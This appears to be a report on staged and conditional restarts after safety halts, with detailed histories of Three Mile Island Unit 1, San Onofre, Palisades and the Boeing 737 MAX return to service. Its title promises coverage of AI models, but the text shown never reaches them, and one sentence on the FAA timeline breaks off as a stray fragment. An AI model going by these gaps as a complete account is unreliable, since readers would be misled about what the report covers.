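# Staged and conditional resumption after safety halts of reactors, aircraft, clinical trials and AI models

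## What it means to resume in stages after a safety halt

On 18 November 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cancelled the order that had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, after two crashes that, as FlightGlobal (2020) reported, killed 346 people. Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), airlines had to make the repairs that a new rule prescribed, put their pilots through new training and carry out maintenance before flying their parked aircraft again.

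A safety halt is a stop to operation, flight, dosing, training or release that a regulator orders, or an operator imposes on itself, because of a safety concern. Reactors, aircraft and drug trials have had such halts for decades, and AI products and models have had them since 2023. Some halts end all at once, but this report covers the many that end in stages or with conditions. It does not assess whether a given halt was justified.

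A staged resumption proceeds in steps, each with more exposure than the last. Exposure is the amount at risk at a given step: a reactor's power level, the number of flights, the number of patients in a trial and their dose, or an AI system's users, tools and permissions. A conditional resumption lasts only while the operator keeps to stated requirements or limits.

Staged and conditional resumption can occur separately. The 737 MAX returned to service conditionally, but the FAA's order did not require stages. Once an airline had modified an aircraft and trained its pilots, the order did not limit how many flights the aircraft could make. A drug trial can resume in stages with no special limit remaining at the end. Its doctors treat one patient, wait, treat three more, and then continue to the full number in the original plan. Three Mile Island Unit 1 combined the two in 1985, when the reactor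 rose to full power through six hold points. At each one, a named authority had to review the results and approve going further.

Some reactors restart after retirement rather than after a safety halt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is handling the return of reactors that their owners had retired, including Palisades in Michigan. Nguyen and Poole's *Reactor Restart Process Overview* describes the process, which involves a panel of senior NRC officials, a round of licensing reviews, and inspections of the restored equipment and training. The NRC also uses some of these tools for plants halted over safety, but at a retired plant the inspectors mainly check that it is fit to run again, and there may be no known fault to fix.

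### Three kinds of halt, and who can lift them

A US nuclear plant can be under an NRC order or a gentler instrument, the confirmatory action letter, which records what the licensee (the company that holds the operating licence) has promised to do. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2024) lists orders to modify, suspend or revoke a licence alongside fines as enforcement powers, and covers the letters in a separate chapter on additional tools. An entry in the NRC's document library (2020) describes a typical letter, in which the company commits to take corrective actions and keep the plant shut until the NRC approves a restart.

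Under that promise, a company that closes its own plant may lose the power to reopen it without permission. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation* covers three plants, Millstone, Salem and Cooper, whose licensees shut them down voluntarily but could not restart them without the NRC's approval.

The NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 0350* (2023) covers plants that have shut down with serious performance or operational problems. Under it, the NRC's regional administrator normally approves the restart, with the agreement of a deputy executive director and the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation. If the Commission ordered the shutdown, the commissioners may have to approve the restart. If the halt rests on a letter, the regional administrator ends it with another letter, which lists what the company has done and how much extra oversight will continue. This changes little in law, because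 the company kept its licence throughout and is only freed from a commitment. Lifting an order changes more, because it restores whatever the order had taken from the licence.

A grounding works differently because it rests on an emergency power. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), the Federal Register text of the 737 MAX rescission, cites the statute that grants this power. The FAA's Administrator may issue an order that takes effect at once after finding an emergency in air commerce that needs immediate action, but the agency must then immediately begin a regular proceeding on the problem. The order is temporary, and the proceeding must produce something to replace it. For the 737 MAX, the replacement was an airworthiness directive, a binding rule on what must happen before an aircraft type may fly.

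So the lifting of the grounding turned a ban on a whole type into a condition on each aircraft. The FAA divided the aircraft into groups to do this:

- US-registered aircraft that the FAA had already certified stayed under the ban until the directive appeared in the Federal Register, and then could not fly before the corrective work.
- Aircraft that received their certificates afterwards left the ban at once, because they would have to match the amended design.
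- Foreign-registered aircraft in US airspace left it at once too. The FAA kept the option of restricting them, under the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, if their home authority did not require the new design or something equally safe.

In its FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020)|

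## How Three Mile Island Unit 1 returned to full power through six hold points

Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had two reactors. On 28 March 1979 part of Unit 2's core melted in the worst accident at a US commercial nuclear plant. Unit 1 was undamaged. Its operator, Metropolitan Edison, had shut it down for refuelling in February, and in June proposed modifications that would have allowed a restart around 1 September. On 2 July the NRC's commissioners ordered the reactor to stay shut until further notice. The NRC's *Crane Clean Energy Center TMI 1 Inspection Plan* now covers a second restart of Unit 1.

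The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), which ended the halt, reviews the reasons for it. The commissioners in 1979 lacked reasonable assurance that the company could run Unit 1 without endangering the public, and they wanted a hearing before any restart. Their 1979 order took effect immediately, although a US licensee normally gets a hearing first. In August 1979 they set up the hearing before a board of judges inside the agency and expected a decision in a little under a year.

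The halt lasted more than six years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held over 155 days of hearings with thirteen parties. The board ruled for the company on equipment, emergency planning and the separation of Unit 1 from the wrecked Unit 2, provided that it corrected various deficiencies. Questions about the company's conduct took much longer to resolve. Operators had cheated on their licence examinations. In 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal count, and no contest to six more, in a case about falsified leak tests at Unit 2 before the accident. The NRC's staff concluded that year that it would probably have found the company below the required standard if it had known of the whole pattern in time. It still accepted GPU Nuclear, which had the same parent company, had become the licensee in 1982 and had since replaced much of its management.

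### The vote of May 1985

On 29 May 1985 the commissioners voted 4–1 to lift the shutdown order. The NRC had still not settled an appeal over operator training or the question of whether Herman Dieckamp, the parent company's president, had misled a congressman about the accident in a 1979 mailgram. The majority found that neither matter raised a serious question about whether the plant could now run safely. The majority read the law as requiring the NRC to lift an emergency order once it has resolved the concerns behind the order, even while other proceedings continue.

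The NRC's commissioners attached two conditions to the restart. GPU Nuclear had to submit a schedule for raising power, with hold points where necessary, and could not start the reactor until NRC staff approved the schedule. The staff had to tell the commissioners how it would watch the plant more closely than usual.

The NRC staff had once proposed a stricter plan, a cap at 25 percent power with inspectors on site round the clock. It was apparently worried about the integrity of the people who would run the plant and about the six years the plant had stood idle. GPU Nuclear preferred a temporary limit of 40 to 45 percent, which it thought would reveal more about the plant and give operators more useful experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposed the restart, replied that 5 percent would serve the staff's purposes and that an accident at 25 percent could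 release more radiation than federal rules allow.

The commissioners rejected the cap. They had found GPU Nuclear competent and honest enough, so they imposed no conditions on grounds of integrity, and they required a gradual increase in power only because the plant had been shut down for so long. Since the hold points did not address any disputed issue, the staff could approve them without the other parties, and the opponents had no say in where they were set.

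James Asselstine, the dissenter, thought the company had failed to show it was fit to hold a licence, and he wanted more hearings. If the plant was to run anyway, he wanted it to spend at least six months at 25 percent power, with the commissioners themselves deciding whether it could go higher. He also wanted NRC inspectors on site day and night for at least a year. Frederick Bernthal voted with the majority because he believed the plant was technically ready, but he too thought the commissioners should have held more hearings, for the sake of public confidence.

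The opponents had already asked the commissioners to suspend the order during a court appeal. The commissioners refused, partly because the reactor's power would rise gradually. GPU Nuclear expected to need ten days to get past 5 percent power and at least 99 days to reach sustained full power, so the commissioners judged the risk during an appeal to be small. But they gave the opponents a few days to go to court. In *Augmented Inspection Program for TMI-1 Restart*, Dircks (1985), the NRC's executive director for operations, reported on 5 June that his staff had approved the schedule. A court stay then kept the reactor shut until October.

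### From first criticality to 48 percent

The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1986), prepared by a board of agency staff, covers the plant from 16 September 1985 to 10 January 1986. On 3 October, 127 days after the vote, operators took the reactor critical, meaning the chain reaction sustained itself. At this stage the reactor gives off almost no heat, and engineers can check how the core behaves. In one test they measured how much boron, which absorbs neutrons, the cooling water needs to keep the reaction steady with all the control rods out. They added too much and the chain reaction died away, so they slowly diluted the water.

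The next test was of natural circulation. Pumps normally drive water through the core and on to the steam generators, where it gives up its heat. If the pumps stop, hot water should still rise from the core while cooler water sinks back, and that flow should be enough to cool a reactor that has shut down. The test was especially relevant at this site because the last pumps had stopped on the morning of the Unit 2 accident. The first attempt did not go smoothly. The test engineers were not fully organised, and their plan did not tell operators how to recover from such an unusual state. When they restarted the pumps, a safety valve on a steam generator lifted.

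Operators connected the generator to the grid on 9 October. Between 13 and 18 October they disconnected the turbine several times to repair failed welds on the drain lines of its steam pipes.

The first big test came at 40 percent power. (The NRC's narrative dates it 19 October and its list of trips 21 October.) Operators cut off the main feedwater, which carries the reactor's heat away as steam, to see whether the reactor would trip, or shut down at once by dropping its control rods. The Unit 2 accident had begun with the same kind of loss of feedwater. The reactor tripped as designed, and engineers then ran another natural-circulation test. But afterwards the safety valves limited the pressure in one steam generator, which the turbine bypass valves should have done. The company gave operators written guidance as an interim fix.

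By 23 October the plant was back on the grid, and it then ran at 48 percent power for about a month while GPU Nuclear trained its crews and watched the steam generators for leaks. Thousands of thin tubes in these vessels keep radioactive reactor water apart from the steam that goes to the turbine. A sulphur compound had corroded the tubes in 1981, and the company had repaired them by expanding them with explosive charges. According to papers in the NRC's files, the company's own review committee approved a climb to 48 percent in January 1984, 21 months before the plant reached that level. The committee gave its approval after three meetings over almost three months, subject to a few prerequisites.

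### Fouling, and a limit that moved

The plant moved up to 75 percent in late November for another month of mostly steady running. At 2:11 a.m. on 1 December it tripped without warning. According to the NRC's *Report No. 50-289/85-28* (1986), a protective relay on the main generator operated when it should not have, after a disturbance on the regional grid, and cut the generator off. With little heat leaving through the turbine, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose until the reactor tripped. The steam safety valves opened, as they had after the October test, and operators took over the bypass valves by hand. They replaced the relay and had the reactor critical again within twelve hours.

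On the way back up, power stuck at about 71 percent. Deposits had fouled the steam generators and raised the water level in one of them to the point where the control system blocks further power increases. The climb had paused four times so that engineers could measure the generators' performance. The inspectors also called these pauses hold points, but they appear to be separate from the six that the NRC had to release.

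GPU Nuclear responded by raising the water-level limit. The control system limited the level to 73 percent of its operating range, while the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, allowed 82.5 percent. GPU Nuclear adopted the manufacturer's limit on 3 December, and the plant reached 75 percent power that evening. For the next step, the company planned to raise the limit to 92 percent after concluding that this would not harm safety. NRC inspectors found that its safety evaluation should have considered from the start the thermal stress that could result if water flooded the steam ports inside the generator.

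Other Babcock & Wilcox plants had already raised the same limit for the same reason. Even so, the plant had reached a limit partway through its return to full power, and the operator had raised it. If an operator can do that, a staged return is only as strict as the review of the new limit. Here, the NRC had to point out a gap in the first version of the analysis.

On 27 December the NRC released the plant to go to full power, but even with the higher water level it could reach only 88 percent. On 2 January 1986 the company ran its last major tests at that power. Operators tripped the turbine to check that the reactor would trip too, and confirmed that emergency feedwater starts automatically when the reactor coolant pumps stop. Two days later, during the restart, the plant tripped from 22 percent because a faulty controller had let water build up in a moisture separator, which dries steam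 on its way through the turbine. After these two trips the fouling had apparently eased, and the plant reached full power. The program finished within a few days of its planned date. The NRC found that Unit 1 then ran at full power into February, apart from a week's shutdown to repair a leaking condenser.

Nobody had planned to clear the deposits by tripping the plant. The steps exposed the problem, and luck seems to have removed it.

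### What the six hold points required

GPU Nuclear could not pass a hold point without approval from Region I, the NRC's office for the north-eastern states. The company had proposed the schedule of hold points and the NRC staff had agreed to it. In its account of the return to full power, the NRC counted six hold points and dated one release, 27 December, but it did not give the power level and specific requirements for each. The 27 December release was probably the sixth, because the NRC called the sixth its final hold point and recorded no later release.

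At each power level the company had set tests to finish, some with the plant running steadily and some in which operators deliberately disturbed it. The company's Test Acceptance Group met during each phase to review the data and any problems. NRC inspectors watched every planned disturbance and some of the steady runs. They also reviewed all the test data and how the company had resolved each exception or deficiency. In practice, the exit criterion (the result a plant must show before it can leave a step) was a finished set of tests with the problems explained to the NRC's satisfaction.

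Region I set up a special restart staff in May 1985. A deputy director from its reactor projects division served on site as restart director, and the senior resident inspector, who already knew the plant, managed the inspections. Inspectors with experience of Babcock & Wilcox reactors joined the operating shifts. They covered all 24 hours of the day when the company was busy and 12 hours when it was not, such as during the quiet running at 75 percent power. After the trip of 1 December, they returned to continuous cover for about 21 hours, until the plant had restarted and settled.

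Inspectors spent 3,936 hours over 17 weeks, equivalent to roughly six people working full time. About two-fifths of those hours were on shift. GPU Nuclear also kept its own quality-assurance monitors on every shift.

The inspectors recorded seven violations, all in the two lowest of five severity levels. Some came from habits formed while the plant was shut down. Workers left scaffolding unsecured where an earthquake might have thrown it against an emergency diesel generator. Others put an emergency feedwater pump out of service for several hours while erecting scaffolding. In its overall ratings, the NRC placed the company in the top category in five areas and the middle category in operations and maintenance.

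The NRC's staff made its harshest remarks in the meetings on the sixth hold point, where it described "an apparent attitude of shortsighted analysis of events". It said that the engineers and managers were not inquisitive enough, and that in some cases they investigated only after the NRC had prodded them. It also complained of thin reviews of a faulty breaker in the reactor protection system and of a leaking cooler. In the outage after the January trip, sealant injected to stop a leak ended up inside a steam generator, and nobody at the company considered what it might do there until the NRC asked.

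None of these questions turned out to involve a serious safety problem, and the NRC granted the release. Still, this is the best evidence that the hold points had some effect. Nearly all the tests had gone well, so the company would easily have passed a check of test results alone. The staff found that the company was not curious enough about its own faults by asking questions in a meeting it had to attend.

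### The opponents' case

A week before the vote, Weiss (1985), general counsel of the Union of Concerned Scientists, put the objections to the commissioners in person in *Statement of Ellyn R. Weiss*. She objected that "the Commission has never been prepared to seriously consider that 'no' is an option". Each time the NRC had prepared to allow a restart, some new fact had stopped it: the cheating, then false statements to the agency, then the guilty plea, then the harassment of workers on the Unit 2 clean-up. She said the company habitually denied each charge and, when it no longer could, moved the person responsible to a comfortable job elsewhere in the group.

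Much in the 1985 decision itself supports her. Three Mile Island Alert, a local citizens' group, filed its motion to suspend the restart order on 20 May, nine days before the commissioners issued it, so the result was hardly in doubt. A board was still examining the Dieckamp mailgram, but the commissioners announced in advance that they would not shut the plant even if it found wrongdoing. They also read the law as requiring them to lift the shutdown order once they were satisfied, so a lasting refusal would have meant revoking the licence, and they rejected a request to do that in the same decision.

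The record of the earlier years is more favourable to the NRC. Chairman Nunzio Palladino answered the dissent by pointing out that the NRC had kept the reactor shut since 1979, and GPU Nuclear estimated that by the end the shutdown was costing its customers $6.7 million a month. According to newspaper reports in TMI Alert's *Island Update 1985* (1985), the five commissioners were split early in 1985 over whether to hold more hearings, while GPU expected the plant to be physically ready by March. The commissioners took the company's conduct seriously for years, but by the spring of 1985 they were mostly discussing how the plant would restart, and Weiss seems right about that period.

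The six hold points tested the equipment well. Welds, a relay and a level controller all failed under real steam and load, after years of inspection in a cold plant had not caught the faults. The hold points also tested the crews in planned and unplanned trips, and the NRC found no trip caused by an operator's mistake. The month at 48 percent was a fair test of the repaired steam generators, which opponents had contested. According to press reports filed with Weiss's statement, the company had asked early that year to keep using tubes with small defects up to 70 percent of the way through the wall, when the limit was 40 percent. The NRC recorded no unplanned shutdown for a leak during the three-month climb to full power, though that is a short time for corrosion to show.

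The staged power increases were much less useful for judging honesty, the opponents' main concern, which the commissioners had excluded from the purpose of the hold points from the start. Integrity problems had come to light through trial transcripts, whistleblowers and criminal investigators, and a higher power level seems unlikely to have exposed another. One small incident during the restart was relevant, though. Inspectors discovered that someone had discarded two problem sheets from a failed test of a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system, the kind of valve that had stuck open at Unit 2. The commissioners had already accepted that Unit 1 staff sometimes threw away leak-test results before the accident, but had decided that this had little bearing on the present. The NRC blamed poor instructions for the discarded sheets and thought the incident out of character. It may well have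 been carelessness, but it was discovered because an inspector was already following that test.

Asselstine's plan would have given more time for such things to surface. He wanted six months at a quarter of full power, but the plant reached 40 percent within three weeks of going critical and never spent much more than a month at one level. The unplanned trip of 1 December did not work as a tripwire, an event fixed in advance that stops a return or sends it back a step. The plant was back at 75 percent in under three days. But a relay caused the trip, not a weakness in the crew, and a longer wait would have taught the operator little about it.

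In its January assessment, the NRC noted that the inspectors' intense scrutiny had probably made the plant staff more attentive than usual, so the good grades might not last. The commissioners had already ordered further combined inspections after six and twelve months of operation.

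## Two later reactor returns, San Onofre at 70 percent power and Palisades

GPU Nuclear always meant to bring Three Mile Island Unit 1 back to full power, and the hold points were checks along the way. In 2012 the operator of San Onofre, a nuclear plant on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego, proposed to restart one of its reactors at no more than 70 percent power. The reactor's steam generators had a fault that full power might make worse, and the company did not plan to repair them.

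### Why Edison chose 70 percent

On 31 January 2012 a steam generator tube in San Onofre's Unit 3 began to leak, and the operator, Southern California Edison, shut the reactor down. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had built new steam generators for both of the plant's reactors, and Unit 3 had used its new ones for only about a year. Inspections found more than 300 tubes in Unit 3 that had worn from rubbing against neighbouring tubes, and eight tubes failed pressure tests. In Unit 2, already shut down for refuelling, only two tubes had this kind of wear. In March the NRC sent Edison a confirmatory action letter, which kept both reactors shut during the agency's review.

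Engineers traced the wear to fluid-elastic instability. Steam and water flowing across the bent tops of the tubes always make them vibrate slightly. Above a critical speed, the flow adds energy to the vibration faster than friction and the film of water on the tubes can absorb it, and the vibration grows until the tubes strike one another. Dry steam makes this worse because it leaves a thinner film. Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated the speed of the steam, and the bars between the tubes held them too loosely to stop the movement.

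Edison's argument depended on that critical speed. At 70 percent power a reactor makes less steam, which flows more slowly and carries more water. Edison calculated that the flow past every tube in Unit 2 would then be below the critical speed and the tubes would stop striking each other. It had already plugged the two worn tubes, along with several hundred others as a precaution. Its October 2012 return-to-service plan proposed running Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent for 150 days, then stopping to inspect the tubes. The 150 days were a maximum, unlike a dwell time, which is the minimum an operator must spend at a step.

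Edison had some evidence for this. Unit 2 had run for more than a year and a half with its new generators, mostly at high power, and only two of its tubes had rubbed together. But Mitsubishi had also calculated that the original design was safe, and nobody had run these generators for months at 70 percent to check the new figure. If a tube bursts, radioactive water from the reactor enters the steam system, which runs outside the containment building. An inspection after five months would catch slow wear, but a tube could fail suddenly before then.

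### The licensing board's ruling

Edison and the NRC's staff saw no need for a hearing. The licence allowed any power up to 100 percent, so 70 percent was already legal, and they regarded the review under the letter as ordinary oversight. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had asked for a hearing in June 2012, arguing that the restart would change the licence in substance, whatever the NRC called it. In November the commissioners sent that question to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, like the one that had heard the Unit 1 case.

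The argument depended on the plant's technical specifications, the detailed operating rules attached to its licence. They required the steam generator tubes to keep their strength over the full range of normal operating conditions, which on a plain reading includes full power. Edison proposed to avoid full power because it could not be confident that the tubes would keep their strength there. In April 2013 it applied for a licence amendment to cap Unit 2 at 70 percent power for one fuel cycle. It also asked the NRC to find that the change posed no significant hazard, which would let the agency approve it before holding a hearing.

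On 13 May 2013 the board ruled for Friends of the Earth. The judges found that the plan would let Edison run Unit 2 beyond the scope of its licence and without being able to meet all of its technical specifications. They also found that the run would be a test or experiment that needed a licence amendment under NRC rules. The review of Edison's plan was therefore in effect a licence amendment proceeding, and the public had a right to request a hearing.

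Edison abandoned the plan on 7 June and announced that it would retire both reactors because it did not know when or whether Unit 2 would restart. In December the commissioners vacated the ruling because the closure had made the case moot, so the ruling does not bind the NRC in later cases.

Its reasoning still seems right. The hold points at Unit 1 in 1985 did not involve any disputed issue, but at San Onofre the power limit was the issue in dispute. If the 70 percent figure was wrong, Edison had no repair to rely on, and the people who doubted the figure had no other formal way to test it.

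### How the NRC controls a restart now

The NRC now has a separate manual chapter for plants that had closed permanently. Plants shut down for poor performance still come under Chapter 0350, and one with the agency's worst performance rating enters that process automatically. In other cases the regional administrator decides, partly based on how much the company still has to learn about its own problems. A company that already understands what went wrong and how to fix it may stay under ordinary oversight.

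A panel of regional and headquarters officials then writes a restart checklist. It must include any finding that the NRC rates white or worse on a scale from green to red, even if it is unrelated to the original shutdown. It also covers management failures and any condition that leaves the NRC unsure whether the company can run the plant safely. Outside evaluators assess the company's safety culture, and the panel checks their work. Before the restart, the panel sends a team of inspectors and holds a public meeting near the site.

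The chapter provides for a single decision to restart, whereas Unit 1 needed six releases in 1985. The panel usually stays in place for one or two quarters afterwards and adjusts the inspections every three months. It can recommend a return to normal oversight only after the plant has run safely and the company has shown that its improvements are working.

The chapter for closed plants, *Inspection Manual Chapter 2562* (2025), is much newer. The NRC first issued it in April 2024 for Palisades but made it general enough for other plants. Here too a panel keeps a list of issues that the company must resolve. The company may send a letter saying it is ready, and the panel gives its own assessment to the regional administrator and the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, who decide whether "any NRC action is warranted".

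That wording suggests a weaker hold point than the letter that ends a halt under Chapter 0350. A plant under Chapter 2562 may already have its operating licence back, in which case the officials seem to be deciding whether to intervene.

Chapter 2562 also shows that the NRC's routine statistics reveal little just after a restart. The agency counts unplanned trips at every reactor as a warning sign, but the count is not valid until the reactor has run for 2,400 hours (100 days) within a year, which in practice takes about two quarters. Even then, a few trips can distort the figure because the reactor has run for so few hours. An indicator of safety system reliability needs at least four quarters.

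### Palisades gets its licence back

Palisades, on the Michigan shore of Lake Michigan, closed in May 2022 for business reasons. No regulator ordered it to stop. Its owner, Entergy, had decided years earlier to close it when its contract to sell electricity ran out. *Palisades Stealth Timeline* (Kamps, 2026) says a leaking seal on a control rod drive brought the shutdown forward by 11 days. Kevin Kamps campaigns against the restart.

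Entergy removed the fuel in June 2022 and certified that the closure was permanent. Once an owner certifies this, its US licence no longer allows it to run the reactor or put fuel in it. Holtec International, which had bought Palisades to dismantle it, asked the NRC in September 2023 for an exemption so that it could reverse this. The agency granted the exemption with a set of licence amendments on 24 July 2025, and Holtec's subsidiary withdrew the certificates on 25 August. The plant could then receive fuel, but it was still far from ready to run. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* page lists these dates.

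Palisades also moved into the NRC's ordinary oversight programme that month, a year before any fuel went into the reactor. Michigan Public's *Palisades nuclear power plant returns to “operating status” three years after shutdown* (2025) reported that Alan Blind, a retired engineer who had worked at the plant, had petitioned the NRC to keep fuel out until Holtec met other requirements, including one on reporting the condition of the steam generator tubes.

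The tubes were a serious problem at Palisades as well. Inspections found that about 1,400 of them had cracks and needed repair. Holtec applied for a licence amendment to repair tubes by sleeving, which means fastening a smaller tube inside the damaged one. It announced in August 2025 that the repairs were complete, but the NRC did not approve sleeving until 30 October, after several rounds of questions. In March 2026 the company submitted an assessment that the generators should meet their criteria through the next operating cycle. Holtec repaired the tubes and went through the formal amendment process, whereas San Onofre's owner had offered a lower power limit in a letter.

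Some of the later steps involved little exposure. FOX 17's *Palisades Nuclear Plant another step closer to restarting* reported that, before loading fuel, crews brought the reactor's main cooling system to its normal temperature and pressure for the first time since 2022. They did this to treat the metal against corrosion, but it also put the pipes under working pressure while the core was empty.

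Sensors at Palisades detected raised levels of airborne radioactivity in a work area on two days in February 2026. Conditions there met the plant's own criteria for stopping work, but on several occasions staff did not alert the radiation protection manager or write the required reports, according to Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026). The NRC recorded two violations of very low safety significance and imposed no penalty, and Holtec said no worker came near the federal dose limit. Still, criteria for stopping work are of little use if staff don't report when they have been met.

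### The tilted fuel assembly

In July 2026 Holtec's *Palisades’ Methodical March Toward Restart Reaches a Major Milestone* (2026) announced that the last major projects, including a new fuel-handling machine, were complete. More than 5,000 smaller jobs remained. WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026) reported that workers began loading fuel on 31 August. Soon afterwards an assembly, one of the bundles of fuel rods that make up the core, tipped 30 degrees after the machine released it. Accounts differ on which day this happened.

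Holtec stopped loading fuel but continued its other restart work. The public learned of the incident from a Reddit post. After the post reached Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, he asked why neither Holtec nor the NRC had mentioned the incident. According to The National's *Incident at Palisades nuclear reactor under review by NRC* (2026), an NRC spokeswoman said that the event had released no radiation and that Holtec did not have to report it. NRC inspectors had been monitoring the fuel handling from the beginning.

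The fall had damaged the top of the assembly, and the normal machine could no longer grip it. Holtec proposed to lift it out with a custom device and a canister, and carry the canister through the equipment hatch to the spent fuel pool in the next building. Workers normally move spent fuel underwater because the water blocks radiation. The plan needed a licence amendment, and Holtec asked for emergency approval without a hearing because a delay could affect its schedule. Kraig Schultz, a resident of Grand Haven, urged the NRC to wait for an independent safety review. WVPE's *Regulators approve plan to remove damaged fuel assembly at Palisades* (2026) reported that the agency approved the plan on 12 October after considering the possibility of an earthquake or a dropped canister.

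Workers removed the damaged assembly the following week, and Holtec called the recovery safe and "error-free", according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly*. Workers could then load fuel again, although the company and the NRC were still investigating why the assembly had tipped. Removing it was therefore enough to allow loading to resume. A stricter exit criterion would have required an explanation first, since the same crews were about to place many more assemblies.

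Around the same time, the NRC told Holtec that it had found a "chilled work environment" in the quality assurance and supply chain departments, where employees hesitated to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation. The agency stressed that it had found no violations and that the rest of the site was healthier. But these departments check the work and the parts, so inspectors could miss faults if employees there don't speak up.

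Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer who advises opponents of the restart, told The National that nine of 15 reactor operators had also failed their examination (*Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*, 2026). He found it ironic that the NRC had allowed Holtec to resume loading fuel.

Holtec had 30 days to propose a remedy. Under the plan described in Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026), an independent team will interview workers in December, report in January and follow up in February. The plant could be close to starting by then. Chapter 0350 would require the panel to track a safety culture review on its restart checklist, but the general inspection areas in Chapter 2562 do not include such a review.

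### Where Palisades stands, and what comes after it

By 30 November 2026 workers at Palisades had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and bolted the head back onto the reactor vessel. The plant, which has produced no electricity since 2022, was in cold shutdown, with its cooling water below 93 degrees Celsius and at atmospheric pressure. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) lists the remaining steps: finishing the work and testing the control and safety systems, heating and pressurising the cooling water, taking the reactor critical, connecting the generator to the grid and raising power.

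None of the public plans for Palisades includes a power level at which the plant must stop until the NRC lets it go higher. The plant will pass through a series of operating modes, from cold shutdown to power operation, and its technical specifications list the equipment that must work in each. Plant staff check the equipment while NRC inspectors watch. A company spokesman said the reactor will go from low to full power over several weeks once the NRC clears the plant to begin, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*. That clearance is the only remaining hold point that Holtec has described. The climb to full power would end well before the NRC's count of unplanned trips became valid.

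The schedule is tight. Holtec first planned to generate power in late 2025, and it has a contract to sell electricity by 1 March 2027. When Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited the plant, he said it might restart by the end of November. Holtec now gives no date and says the plant will run when the work is complete and it meets all requirements.

Three Mile Island Unit 1, which closed again in 2019 and is now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, may be next. Its owner, Constellation, wants to restart it under the same chapter. *Crane Clean Energy Center/Three Mile Island Unit 1 Restart Inspection Plan* (Carfang, 2025) is meant to confirm that the plant is ready in the second half of 2027. The projected direct inspection time is about 7,800 hours, roughly twice what the NRC spent on the 1985 restart. About a third of that would go to examining two classes of 30 operators.

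The NRC now does most of this work before a reactor starts. Its inspectors had spent more than 5,400 hours at Palisades by March 2026, five months before fuel loading, according to Jason Kozal, a co-chair of the restart panel, in Nuclear News' *RIC session addresses reactor restarts* (2026). The Crane plan contains no power steps either, but it includes something like a dwell time for the organisation. Before the NRC authorises a restart, inspectors must examine how the company finds and fixes its own problems, and they are to schedule the examination late enough for the company's programme for doing so to have a track record.

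## How the Boeing 737 MAX returned with new training and limits

The FAA, like the NRC at Palisades, did most of its checking before the 737 MAX returned to service. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, called the plane's 20-month grounding the longest of any jetliner in US history. According to the FAA's final review (2020), more than 40 of its staff worked full time on the case and spent over 60,000 hours on it.

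Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, one sensor wrongly showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. The false reading set off MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which tilts the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the rules allow. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and it could activate again five seconds after the pilots countered it with their trim switches.

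The FAA had already tried a lighter condition. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it let the MAX keep flying but ordered airlines to add instructions for handling a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. The second crash came four months later.

### What each aircraft needed

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the grounding with Airworthiness Directive 2020-24-02. The directive covered 72 US-registered aircraft, out of 390 worldwide. The FAA estimated that the required work would take up to 92 hours per aircraft and cost at most $11,610, apart from a test flight and some paperwork.

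The most important change was new software for the two flight control computers. MCAS now reads both angle-of-attack sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight and warning lights come on. MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots' trim switches no longer reset it. The software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so pilots can always control the nose with the column alone.

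Each computer now also checks the other's commands to the stabiliser. Neither crash involved a computer fault, but while reviewing the system Boeing and the FAA found a very unlikely one that could have moved the stabiliser dangerously unless the pilots reacted in time. The original design had relied on pilots reacting quickly, and the FAA now wanted safety not to depend on this after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. Boeing asked the agency to reword its remarks on timeliness, arguing that pilots are expected to respond to any emergency reasonably promptly, but the FAA kept the wording.

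New display software fixed an alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had accidentally linked the alert to an optional gauge, so it worked only on aircraft with the gauge. It now appears on every MAX when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds.

The wiring took up to 79 of the 92 hours of labour. Some of the wires that control the stabiliser ran so close together that a short circuit could have made it move by itself. A 2007 rule, which applied to the MAX but not to older 737s, requires more separation. Mechanics rerouted the wires in 12 areas. One commenter objected that a short circuit would cause continuous movement, not the repeated commands that the directive was meant to stop. The FAA answered that the aircraft had to meet the rule. The NRC's restart checklists can also include faults unrelated to the shutdown.

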